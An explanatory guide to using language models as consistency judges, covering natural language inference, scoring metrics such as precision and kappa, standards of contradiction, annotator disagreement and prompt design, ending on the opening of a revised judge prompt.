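# Using language models to judge whether statements are consistent: accuracy, stated confidence and known biases

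## What it means to ask a language model whether two statements can both be true

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Someone can give it two statements and ask whether both can be true. A model used this way is a consistency judge, and its answer, usually "contradiction" or "no contradiction", is the verdict. People use such judges to look for contradictions in material that is too long, or split into too many pieces, to check by hand.

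The prompt is short and contains an instruction that defines a contradiction, the two statements, the permitted answers and often a few worked examples. In many set-ups the model must also give a reason in a sentence or two, and in some it must give a stated confidence, which is a number for how likely its verdict is to be right. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, searched company privacy policies for promises that other passages of the same policy undercut. One worked example in the prompt pairs a promise not to share personal information with third parties for marketing with a passage about giving user data to advertising partners for personalised ads. The right answer is "contradiction", which the model must return with a short explanation in a fixed format that a program can read.

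Other judges return a score. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built an assistant that compares a fact from one article with passages from the rest of the encyclopedia and gives it an inconsistency score between 0 and 1, so that human editors can start with the likeliest cases. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, used a judge to search OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, for rules that no single response could satisfy together. Judges also check what models write. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hallucination, meaning plausible but wrong output, lists internal contradiction as one type of error. In *AbductionBench*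 (2026), a judge marks each numbered step in a model's reasoning that a later step contradicts without acknowledging it.

Asking a language model whether two statements can both be true is an example of what researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The practice appeals mostly because of its cost, and *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes language models as a cheaper alternative to human experts. The same paper separates judging an answer against a known correct one from judging qualities such as usefulness or creativity, where no answer key exists. Judging consistency has something in common with both. The model has no answer key, but the question usually has a correct answer, which people can work out and compare with the model's verdict.

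### Consistent is not the same as true

*Other logical notions*, a textbook chapter from the Open Logic Project, gives the example of two sentences, one stating that Jane's only brother is shorter than her and the other that he is taller than her. Logic can show that no conceivable scenario makes both true, but not which of them is true, if either is. If "younger" replaced "taller" in the second sentence, both could be true, but a reader still wouldn't know whether either was.

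Two statements can also be consistent when both are false. LibreTexts' *Recognizing Inconsistency and Contradiction* gives the example "Abraham Lincoln is my mother" and "Abraham Lincoln is your mother". These are consistent because nothing in the meaning of either rules out the other. A judge that flags the pair because Lincoln was nobody's mother is checking facts, which requires a different instruction. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a fact-checking prompt, which covers any claim in a response that conflicts with reliable information about the world. Fact-checking requires knowledge of the world, whereas a consistency judge can work mostly from the two statements and the ordinary meanings of their words.

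Judging whether two statements can both be true always involves some background assumptions. "Everybody left the room" and "John is still in the room" look incompatible, but LibreTexts points out that John could be a teddy bear. People disagree about how much background a judge should assume, and about whether to count a pair as inconsistent when both statements could be true but are misleading when read together.

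Two true statements can't contradict each other, so if a verdict of "contradiction" is correct, at least one of the statements is false. The verdict doesn't show which one, but it is still useful to an editor because it means there is an error to find. A verdict of "no contradiction" doesn't show that either statement is true. Rules need a slightly different definition of inconsistency because they aren't true or false in the ordinary sense. Xie and colleagues count two rules as inconsistent if some feasible situation triggers both and no behaviour in that situation can satisfy both.

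A set of statements can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent. Suppose we are told that Lincoln is taller than Jones, Jones is taller than Shorty, and Shorty is taller than Lincoln. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. A model that judges only two statements at a time will find every pair consistent and miss the contradiction.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

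Researchers worked on this task long before the present generation of models, under the name natural language inference (NLI). They worked on programs that label the relation between two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained these labels to about 2,500 online workers without using any of the three words. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", but not the photograph itself, and wrote three new captions for it. One had to be definitely true ("There are animals outdoors", an entailment), one had to be a caption that might be true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick", neutral), and one had to be definitely false ("The pets are sitting on a couch", a contradiction).

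A consistency judge only needs to separate contradiction from entailment and neutrality, because an entailed or neutral hypothesis can be true alongside the premise. The order in which the judge reads the statements also shouldn't matter, because if one statement contradicts another, the second contradicts the first. Entailment does depend on direction, since the statement about running dogs entails the one about animals outdoors but not the reverse.

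The couch example also shows that "contradiction" has a looser meaning in NLI than in logic. In logic, one of two contradictory statements must be true and the other false. Both captions would be false if the dogs were asleep on the grass, so logicians would call the captions contraries. Work on language models generally ignores this distinction.

The collection contained 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, Bowman and colleagues had four more people choose a label. If at least three of the five people chose the same label, it became the gold label, the answer against which a program's output is scored. About 98% of these pairs got a gold label, though all five people agreed on only 58%. A gold label is therefore a majority opinion, and full agreement can be rarer on other datasets. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined two later NLI datasets and found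 that all four annotators agreed on about 44% of the items in one and 22% in the other.

With so many labelled pairs, researchers could train classifiers, which are programs whose internal weights are adjusted until their output matches the labels. A classifier takes in two texts and returns one of the three labels, quickly and with little computation. *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) applied the three labels to pairs of contract clauses. But classifiers work best on text similar to what they were trained on. Brackin cites models that score above 90% on general NLI benchmarks, and one, trained on two of the standard datasets, that scored 66% on a test about statute law. This is partly because classifiers can reach high scores through shortcuts, such as relying on how many words the two texts share, and a shortcut that works on photo captions may fail on legal prose.

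A prompted language model needs no training on labelled pairs for the task. The user defines a contradiction in ordinary language and can change the definition by editing the prompt. The model can also give reasons and read the context around a statement. It can still make the three-way judgments of the older task, as language models do in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026). Some systems use both a trained NLI model and prompted language models. Brackin used an NLI model as a first screen and language models as the judges, and found in a pilot that the NLI model had failed to flag 89% of the pairs that the judges confirmed. Nobody had labelled those pairs by hand, so the NLI model may have missed real contradictions, or the language models may have raised false alarms.

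A trained classifier normally comes with a score on a held-out test set, although that score may transfer badly to other data. A newly written prompt has no such score, so its error rate is unknown until someone labels a sample of pairs and counts the mistakes.

### Scoring a judge on one hundred pairs

Suppose people have labelled 100 pairs of statements and found 20 of them contradictory. The judge, which has not seen the labels, flags 25 pairs as contradictions, and 16 of those flags are right. It has therefore flagged 9 pairs wrongly, missed 4 contradictions and correctly left 71 pairs unflagged.

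| | Contradictory (gold label) | Compatible (gold label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the pair | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Judge does not flag it | 4 | 71 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of all examined pairs that really are contradictory, is 20 / 100 = 20%. Four measures come straight from the cells:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the gold label: (16 + 71) / 100 = 87%.
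- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of contradictory pairs that the judge flags: 16 / 20 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of compatible pairs that the judge wrongly flags: 9 / 80 = 11%.
- Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are contradictory: 16 / 25 = 64%.

Accuracy, the figure people quote most readily, makes this judge look better than it is. A judge that never flagged a contradiction would match the gold label on all 80 compatible pairs and score 80%. Someone checking the flags cares more about precision, which is 64% here, so about one flag in three is a false alarm. If the priority is to let no contradiction through, sensitivity matters more, and this judge misses four contradictions in 20.

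Kappa is meant to discount the agreement expected by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, gives the formula as observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. In Cohen's kappa, the most common version, chance agreement is how often the judge and the human labellers would agree if they decided at random but kept their own rates, with the judge flagging 25% of pairs and the people calling 20% contradictory. They would both say "contradictory" on 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of the pairs and both say "compatible" on 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, for a total of 0.65. Observed agreement is 0.87, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.22 / 0.35, or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that never flags a pair would get 0, which means agreement no better than chance.

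Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement, which I think most readers will find easier. The judge and the labels disagree on 13% of pairs, a little over a third of the 35% expected by chance. They also describe other definitions of chance. If both sides tossed fair coins, chance agreement would be 50% and the same table would give a kappa of 0.74, so a kappa is hard to compare with other results unless the definition of chance is reported with it.

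The base rate matters more than any of this when a judge is used outside the test set. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, explain that, for medical tests, sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay roughly fixed as a disease becomes rarer, while precision falls. If the same judge is run on 1,000 pairs, 30 of them contradictory, it catches 80% of the 30 (24 pairs) and wrongly flags about 11% of the other 970 (about 109 pairs). Precision drops from 64% to 18%, and kappa from 0.63 to about 0.26. Base rates this low are realistic. Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there, and the share among all possible pairs of facts must be far smaller, since most pairs are unrelated.

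Assuming a fixed false-positive rate is questionable for consistency judges. A judge that wrongly flags 11% of closely matched pairs will probably flag far fewer pairs of statements about unrelated things. The choice of pairs can therefore change both the base rate and the error rate.

When a judge gives scores, each cut-off produces a different table, and a lower cut-off catches more contradictions but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen contradictory pair of statements scores higher than a randomly chosen compatible pair, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. With 20 contradictory and 80 compatible pairs, there are 1,600 possible comparisons, and an AUROC of 75% means that the contradictory pair scores higher in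 the equivalent of 1,200 of them.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a pair that scored 0.9 now scores 0.45. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, determines whether the scores can be taken at face value. Of the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are right.

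## Deciding what will count as a contradiction

Accuracy, precision and kappa all compare a judge's verdicts with gold labels, so they mean little if the judge and the human labellers use different definitions of a contradiction. Before writing any prompt, someone setting up a judge therefore needs to decide how strict the standard will be and what the judge may assume about anything the statements leave out.

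### Strict and pragmatic contradictions

Suppose a company promises in its privacy policy that "we do not sell your data" and, several sections later, writes "we share identifiers with advertisers". Both statements can be true, because a company can share data without selling it. They are therefore not a strict contradiction, which is a pair of statements about the same thing, time and conditions that cannot both be true. They may still be a pragmatic contradiction, in which both statements could be true but one undermines the impression the other gives. Someone who reads only the promise probably won't expect advertisers to receive anything.

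Brackin used the pragmatic standard, under which a pair counts as a contradiction if the described practice violates what a reasonable consumer would expect after reading the promise. Similarly, under American consumer law, a technically true statement can be deceptive if it gives a false overall impression. The standard suits consumer protection, but it requires the judge to guess what a reader would expect, and people will guess differently.

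The definition of a word can turn a pragmatic contradiction into a strict one. In the 2022 settlement with the retailer Sephora, California's attorney general determined that sharing data with advertising partners was a "sale" under the state's privacy law. If "sell" has that meaning in the policy, the promise not to sell data and the statement that it is shared with advertising partners can't both be true. A prompt for legal documents should therefore include the definitions that apply.

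Brackin also calls "We only share data when legally required" and "we share data with advertising partners" a pragmatic contradiction, which is debatable. "Only" rules out all other sharing, so one of the statements is false unless the law requires the company to share data with advertisers. Brackin reserves "logical" for direct negations, such as "we collect X" and "we do not collect X", which older rule-based software could match. A prompt that used this narrow definition would lead a strict judge to miss real contradictions.

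NLI researchers often use a standard in between. de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, found the strict definition too narrow to be useful. They count two sentences as contradictory if the two are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" qualify, even though each could have sold the other a boat. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* uses a prompt with an even lower standard, under which the second statement only has to be "most likely false" given the first.

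An editor looking for possible errors may prefer a looser standard, since a false alarm takes only a minute to read and dismiss. Anyone who plans to announce that a document contradicts itself needs the strict standard. A judge can also label contradictions that meet the strict standard separately from those that meet only the looser one, so that the two are not counted together.

### Assumptions that decide the verdict

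Almost any two sentences become compatible if they are about different people. De Marneffe and colleagues therefore assume that matching descriptions refer to the same person or thing unless there is clear evidence against it. One of their texts describes a woman who stabbed her partner because she didn't want to watch a football match. They pair it with "A woman passionately wanted to watch the game" and treat the two women as the same person, so the pair counts as a contradiction.

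The assumption that two statements describe the same thing can also fail for events. Two reports of attacks on Iraqi convoys gave different places and different numbers of dead soldiers, but such attacks were frequent, so the reports probably described different ones. President Kennedy's assassination was a single event, so a text that places it in Texas contradicts one that places it in Washington.

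Statements can also be unclear about when something happens. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, discuss a premise in which you are halfway to the subway when you decide to walk to work. In the hypothesis, you wake up early and decide to walk instead of taking the subway. The hypothesis contradicts the premise if it means you decided before leaving home, but follows from it if it means you decided on the way. Jayaweera and Dorr attribute disagreements about timing, and about whether two descriptions refer to the same thing, to vague instructions, which a clearer rule can fix.

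Conditions and exceptions also need a rule. A promise not to share data "except with service providers" is compatible with a passage about sharing it with service providers. Brackin's prompt also excludes pairs that concern different types of data, user groups or products, and pairs in which the promise's hedging allows the practice. Judges may not follow such exclusions even when they are written down. For example, Brackin's panel confirmed 8 of 30 pairs that a later filter for standard exceptions would have discarded.

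The software that de Marneffe and colleagues built used ranges for numbers, so that "over 100" is compatible with 200. The same principle can apply to rounding. If one article gives a city's population as 5 million and another as 4.97 million, the figures agree to the precision of the less precise one.

The hardest choice concerns reports of what someone else said or believed. After police shot Jean Charles de Menezes in London, eyewitnesses said he had jumped over a ticket barrier, while leaked documents suggested he had walked into the station casually. Both reports can be accurate about what their sources said. De Marneffe and colleagues still label the pair a contradiction, because someone comparing accounts of an event wants to know that they differ.

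That choice can also badly distort studies of how errors spread between AI agents. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip together and one of them had the wrong destination. The original judge compared each agent's messages with six known facts and was told to flag any incompatible statement. It therefore counted messages such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" as contradictions, even though an agent that writes this has caught the error. When all the agents could read one another's messages, the average share of facts contradicted rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like the error spreading through the team.

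Rodrigues had three models label the messages again, separating values that an agent asserted from values that it attributed to someone else. Sharing messages still raised the rate by 0.20 when every mention was counted, but when only assertions were counted, the change was −0.02, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Humans have not yet confirmed the models' labels, but the example still shows why a prompt should specify whether reported claims count.

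### Cassie and the coffee

"Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" can both be true, though they look contradictory, if Cassie has the daily chore of buying coffee for her coworkers. This explanation is a witness, a concrete situation offered as evidence that two statements can both hold. Under the strict standard, one coherent witness shows that a pair isn't contradictory, however unusual the situation. Under the "extremely unlikely" standard, how likely the situation is also matters, and buying coffee for coworkers is quite ordinary.

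Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, who use this example in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, tested whether models can invent such explanations. They took 275 pairs of statements whose most common label was "contradiction" from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair. None of the 275 was labelled unanimously, and on average 62% of the labels were "contradiction". A judge model agreed that 195 of the pairs were contradictory, and 13 models each wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of the 195. An explanation succeeded if the judge found that it didn't contradict the first statement, and that the second statement followed from the first statement and the explanation together.

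The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on about 62% of the pairs, whether or not it reasoned at length before answering. None of the ten open-weight models got above 55%. However, this task is harder than showing that two statements are compatible. "Cassie sometimes fetches coffee for her boss" suggests how both statements could be true, but would fail the test because it doesn't imply that she buys coffee every day. It's also hard to say what counts as a good explanation. Two of the researchers rated 104 explanations and agreed on 76% of them, with a kappa of 0.43.

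Chan and colleagues found that doubling the length of a model's output was associated with 44% lower odds of success, after controlling for which model wrote the explanation and how many people had called the pair contradictory. The extra reasoning didn't necessarily do harm, since models may write more when they are stuck. For someone building a judge, it matters more that a model's failure to find a witness is weak evidence that none exists.

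### Seven types of contradiction

De Marneffe and colleagues also sorted contradictions by the feature of the text that creates them. They counted how often each type appeared in 131 contradictory pairs they collected from news reports, Wikipedia and other real sources, and in a dataset other researchers had built to test entailment.

| Type | Example | Real texts | Entailment dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
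| Antonym | Capital punishment is a catalyst for crime / is a deterrent to crime | 9.2% | 15.0% |
| Negation | Juries and not judges must impose a death sentence / only judges can | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| Number | An explosion killed more than 50 civilians / 28 confirmed dead so far | 29.0% | 8.8% |
| Factive or modal (wording that settles whether something happened) | The bombers had not managed to enter the embassy / they entered it | 6.9% | 5.0% |
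| Structure | Santer succeeded Delors / Delors succeeded Santer | 3.1% | 16.3% |
| Lexical (incompatible phrases) | A commission said a minister did nothing wrong / it accuses her | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| World knowledge | Microsoft's Israeli branch, one of its first abroad, dates from 1989 / Microsoft was established in 1989 | 13.0% | 27.5% |

Antonyms, negation and mismatched numbers account for about 56% of the contradictions from real texts but only a third of those in the entailment dataset. Software can often catch these types without understanding the whole sentence. A judge's score therefore depends partly on the mix of types in its test set, and the score is misleading if that mix differs from the one in the documents the judge will later check.

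Some of these examples are contradictions only under the looser standard. If 28 deaths had been confirmed, more than 50 people could still have died. Microsoft could in principle have been founded in 1989 and opened a branch in Israel that year. None of the seven types covers the pair "we do not sell your data" and "we share identifiers with advertisers", because each type applies only to statements that are unlikely to be true together.

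### Consistent pairs in an inconsistent set

Any two of the statements "Lincoln is taller than Jones", "Jones is taller than Shorty" and "Shorty is taller than Lincoln" can be true together, but all three can't. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) calls a group like this a minimal unsatisfiable subset, meaning that the group is inconsistent but removing any one statement makes the rest consistent.

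Such groups can be much larger. One of their constructions amounts to a ring of switches, each on or off, with one statement for each neighbouring pair that the two switches match or that they differ. Each "differ" statement means a change of setting, and a full trip around the ring must end at the setting where it began, so the statements can all be true only if the number of "differ" statements is even. With 30 switches and an odd number of "differ" statements, the 30 statements are inconsistent, but any 29 of them are consistent.

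Checking every pair among 30 statements takes 435 verdicts and would still miss contradictions that arise only when three or more statements are combined. It also produces false alarms. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out that the chance of at least one flag grows with the number of statements, which makes it impractical to declare a document inconsistent after a single flag. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of compatible pairs and its errors were independent, a consistent set of 30 statements would get at least one flag about 99% of the time.

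Another option is to show the judge the whole set at once. He and colleagues gave models about 30 claims with a few contradictions among them and asked for the largest consistent subset. On claims based on small edits to Wikipedia, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the claims it should have kept. When a program used the same model to test smaller groups, narrow down each conflict and remove as little as possible, it kept 97%. On an easier dataset, the model kept 98% without the program. The conflicts in the Wikipedia test were all between two claims, so these results are little evidence of how well models find a three-way cycle.

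### How far people disagree, and why

People often disagree on these labels, even when they have plenty of time. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had five people label each of 225 text pairs, and all five agreed on 105 (47%). Their confidence, rated from 1 to 6, averaged 5.4 on unanimous pairs and 4.7 on pairs where they split three to two, so people on both sides of a disagreement can be fairly sure of their answer.

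These figures probably overstate how much people disagree on an ordinary pair. Riedler and colleagues used only pairs that earlier annotators labelled neutral. Choi (2026) notes in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* that ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which just three of the original five annotators agreed. VariErr, where Hong and colleagues found full agreement on about 44% of pairs, takes its pairs from ChaosNLI.

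Some disagreement between annotators is error. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes how VariErr used two rounds of annotation to separate errors from real differences of reading. In the first round, four annotators labelled about 500 pairs and explained each label in a sentence, which gave 1,933 labels with explanations. In the second, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. A label that fails this check is probably a mistake, and if two different labels for the same pair both pass, the pair has more than one reasonable reading.

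Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break the error in a label into parts:

label given = correct label + difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + chance on the day

Some errors reflect lasting differences between people, so an annotator without medical knowledge may get a claim about vitamin D wrong every time. Others are slips, as when a tired annotator gets an easy claim right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all these kinds of error when they fitted their model to VariErr. Each kind has a different remedy. Adding annotators reduces the effect of one person's habits, and asking the same person twice reveals slips, but neither helps with a sentence that most people misread.

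Hong and colleagues found lasting habits in VariErr too. One annotator chose "neutral" for 44% of labels and another for nearly 60%. Some annotators also gave the same reason for different labels. For example, two could both note that the premise never mentions something in the hypothesis, but one would call the pair neutral and the other a contradiction. They understood the text in the same way but had no rule for how to label a hypothesis that includes something the premise doesn't mention.

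Choi found that features such as the words "not", "every" and "only", which make logical relations harder to follow, explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement across 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs. Many disputed pairs are simple. For "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful", 25 people chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Both sentences can be true, so they don't contradict each other under the strict standard, and the 26 people were probably applying a looser one.

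In specialised fields, agreement between annotators seems to depend on how clearly the labels separate the cases. For *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people labelled 101 pairs of medical regulations as agreeing, diverging or silent. One worked from definitions and the other from what a company running a trial would have to do. Their labels matched for 90% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.85, though four pairs remained borderline even after discussion of the source papers. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026) used a finer scale for medical answers, with labels such as "complementary" and "divergent" between "consistent" and "contradictory". Two annotators agreed on 73% of 200 pairs, with a kappa of 0.66. When a model judged the pairs they agreed on, 14 of its 18 errors were on pairs they had labelled "complementary".

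Models also do better where people agree. The judge that Chan and colleagues used matched the most common human label on 75% of the ChaosNLI pairs in their study, and on every pair where at least 90 of the 100 people had chosen the same label. Much of the apparent model error on the full set may therefore be uncertainty about the right answer.

Some evidence suggests that models label too few things as contradictions, but it comes from a different task. Riedler and colleagues replaced each text premise with the photograph it described and tested 13 models that can read images. The models were right on 81% to 100% of the items that most people labelled entailment, but on only 4% to 42% of those labelled contradiction, which they tended to label "entailment" or "neutral" instead. The models were fairly small, and the text pairs had been chosen because they were neutral, so the study can't show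 whether models make the same mistake when both statements are text.

### Criteria for the judge and the labellers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a compact definition for checking a model's answers. A response contradicts itself if it keeps incompatible claims about the same object, value or conclusion, under the same conditions, and doesn't resolve the conflict. Even with this definition, only 49% of the contradictions flagged by one of the judges they tested matched the human labels, compared with 99% of its flags for leaked reasoning notes, which are easier to spot. A longer list of rules won't remove every disagreement, but it can settle many of the cases above in advance. For the strict standard, it might read:

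1. Answer "contradiction" only if no possible situation makes both statements true. Don't check whether either statement is true in fact.
2. Assume that matching descriptions refer to the same person, thing or event, unless the text suggests otherwise or such events are common.
3. Assume the same time and conditions unless the statements give different ones. Apply every stated exception, and use any definitions supplied with the text.
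4. Let a rounded number stand for any value that rounds to it, and "over 100" for any larger number.
5. Compare what the writers assert. A report of somebody else's claim doesn't count as the writer's own, unless the task is to compare different accounts.
6. If one statement doesn't mention something in the other, that alone is not a contradiction.
7. Before answering "contradiction", try to describe a situation in which both statements hold. If one fits these rules, answer "no contradiction", even if it is unusual.
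8. If both can be true but one would mislead someone who had read only the other, answer "no contradiction" and add the note "misleading together".
9. If two reasonable readings lead to different answers, write "unclear" and give both readings.

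## Writing the question for the judge

The criteria above define a contradiction, but whoever writes the prompt also has to decide how to split up the documents, how much surrounding text to include, which labels to allow, and whether the judge should give its reasons before its verdict.

### Cutting text into statements

A model can miss a contradiction in a long sentence when the other details agree with the evidence. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives two versions of a claim about APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Both correctly describe its effects on two proteins, but one adds that APOE4 delays the degeneration of certain neurons and the other that APOE4 causes it. An NLI model that checked each version as a whole labelled both as supported by the evidence. When the same model checked the three parts of each version separately, it correctly rejected the claim that APOE4 causes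 the degeneration.

A language model usually does the splitting, and it needs instructions too. The splitting prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) requires claims that a checker can verify independently. The model must split a conjunction whenever its two halves could get different labels, keep every date, quantity and negation, and add no facts. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) requires "decontextualized" claims, which make sense without the text around them. For example, "We never do this" would become "The company never sells its users' data". An exception should stay in the same claim as its rule. If the splitter cuts "We do not share data, except with service providers" after "data", the judge will find a contradiction that the policy doesn't contain.

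Some statements are only implied. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) checks a chatbot's replies claim by claim. It splits "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" into a claim about embroidery and a claim about what the speaker knew. It works on a whole reply at once, because splitting replies into sentences first lost some implied claims and references to earlier sentences.

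The splitter can also create or remove contradictions. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, altered a year in each of 176 biographies of well-known people and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, split them into claims. When the model was instructed to correct errors, 4.3% of its claims contradicted the biography, usually because it had restored the true year. With five other instructions, including one to use only the passage, the rate was between 0.2% and 0.5%. Even those figures are too high, because some of the flagged claims were faithful to the text and others were broken fragments. One fragment read "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet", probably because the software treated the full stop in "St. Louis" as the end of a sentence.

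If the model that splits a text into claims corrects a wrong date without flagging the change, it may remove a contradiction the editor wants to find. The safest instruction is to copy each claim as the text states it, even if it is wrong. Comparing each claim with its source before judging any pairs also helps.

### How much context to include

Lewis and colleagues give the example of two claims about an assistant's brother, one placing him out of town and the other in the city. The claims are compatible if the assistant has two brothers, but in the original conversation they were clearly about the same one. They tested how much the conversation matters on 250 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts an earlier remark and 250 in which nobody does. GPT-5 detected 15% of the contradictions when it was given only the separate claims and 86% when it was also given the full dialogue. Its precision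 rose from 69% to 86%.

GPT-5 did slightly better still when given the whole dialogue without splitting, catching 87% of the contradictions with a precision of 92%. Splitting may therefore be unnecessary when the text is short and the model is strong. It helped some weaker models more. Given the full dialogue, DeepSeek-V3 caught 61% of the contradictions when it also had a list of claims from earlier turns, and 34% without the list. Removing the list barely changed GPT-5's results.

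For a pair of statements from a long document, useful context includes the surrounding paragraph, any definitions and exceptions that apply, and the date of each text. But adding the entire document worked badly in the one test on rules for AI systems described below.

### Labels, reasons and examples

The labels have to match the question. Many fact-checking prompts ask whether a source supports a claim, and "not supported" covers far more than contradiction. When Lewis and colleagues had people label 888 claims from chatbot replies, 470 lacked support, but only 8 of those contradicted the source. The rest were mostly opinions or claims the source didn't address. *EvoTrustRAG* separates "contradicted" from "not enough information" for this reason.

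Two labels, "contradiction" and "no contradiction", are usually enough for a consistency judge. If the prompt also allows "unclear", it should reserve that label for pairs with two reasonable readings. Otherwise, the judge may use it for any difficult pair.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, asked a model separately whether it could verify a statement and whether it could refute it. The model could do neither for the statement that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered America. The same approach could work for pairs of statements, using one prompt to request a situation in which both are true and another to request an argument that no such situation exists. If the judge produces both a situation and an argument, or neither, a person should look at the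 pair.

The order of the explanation and the verdict matters because a language model writes its answer in sequence, so an explanation written after the verdict can't change it. The order matters less for models that reason at length before their visible answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves first with judges that gave only a verdict. Leaving out the explanation generally made judgments less consistent on the easier test set. On the harder one, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly. The judges were rating and comparing responses, so these results may not carry over to judging contradictions.

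Some programs read the judge's verdict from the probabilities of the first token (the first word or piece of a word it would produce) instead of letting it write an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this on judges that chose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. On pairs where a judge would have done this, swapping the two responses changed the verdict read from the first token 90% of the time, compared with 48% when the judge wrote its answer out. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so someone who measured only accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

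Worked examples can make a judge much more accurate. Removing them from Lewis and colleagues' system reduced DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at spotting unsupported replies from 82% to 70%. For a consistency judge, the most useful examples are probably pairs near the boundary between consistent and inconsistent, such as a promise with an exception, or two statements that are compatible but misleading together. The examples should include both verdicts, and none should appear in the test set.

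The judge should quote the words that conflict. Wang and colleagues' prompt lets the judge report a contradiction only if it can locate two specific, incompatible passages. A program can then check that both quotations appear in the text, which catches invented quotations before anyone spends time on them.

### The LegalWiz prompt

Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, published a complete prompt for judging pairs of sentences from legal documents. They generated 50 documents for a fictional aerospace company and planted contradictions in them, both within and between documents. Software then selected pairs of sentences with similar meanings, and an NLI model screened them. Pairs that it labelled as contradictions, or about which it was unsure, went to GPT-4o with this prompt:

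| Part of the prompt | What it does |
|---|---|
| An opening that casts the model as an expert at detecting logical contradictions | Sets the task. "Logical" suggests the strict standard, but no definition follows. |
| The two sentences, numbered and in quotation marks | Separates the text from the instructions. The model gets no surrounding text, document titles or dates. |
| "Do these sentences make opposing claims about the same subject?" | Makes the model check that the sentences are about the same thing. |
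| "Are they logically incompatible?" | Applies the strict test in general terms. |
| "Could both be true in the same context?" | Applies nearly the same test from the other side, which encourages the model to look for a witness. |
| A question about whether the sentences discuss different aspects of one topic | Discourages the model from flagging pairs that merely share a topic. |
| A fixed format with a true-or-false verdict, a brief explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1 | Lets a program read the answer. The verdict comes first, so the explanation can't affect it. |
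| A sample answer of "false" with a confidence of 0.8 | Shows the format. It includes no sentences, so it can't show where the boundary lies. |

The prompt is clear and easy to reuse, but GPT-4o was given only two isolated sentences, while the people who labelled the pairs also read the surrounding text. The labellers also seem to have used a looser standard of contradiction. In one pair, the first sentence requires a vendor to return or destroy confidential documents when a contract ends, and the second allows the vendor to disclose confidential information as soon as the contract ends. The labellers called this a contradiction, although the sentences are strictly compatible, because a vendor could destroy every document and still tell people what was in them.

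These differences make the scores hard to interpret. Within documents, GPT-4o found 76% of the contradictions, with a precision of 74%. Between documents, it found 88%, but with a precision of only 32%. Missing context may explain some of its false alarms, and the lack of a defined standard may explain some of its apparent errors.

A revised prompt could fix both problems:

> Decide whether statements A and B can both be true. Use the criteria and definitions below.
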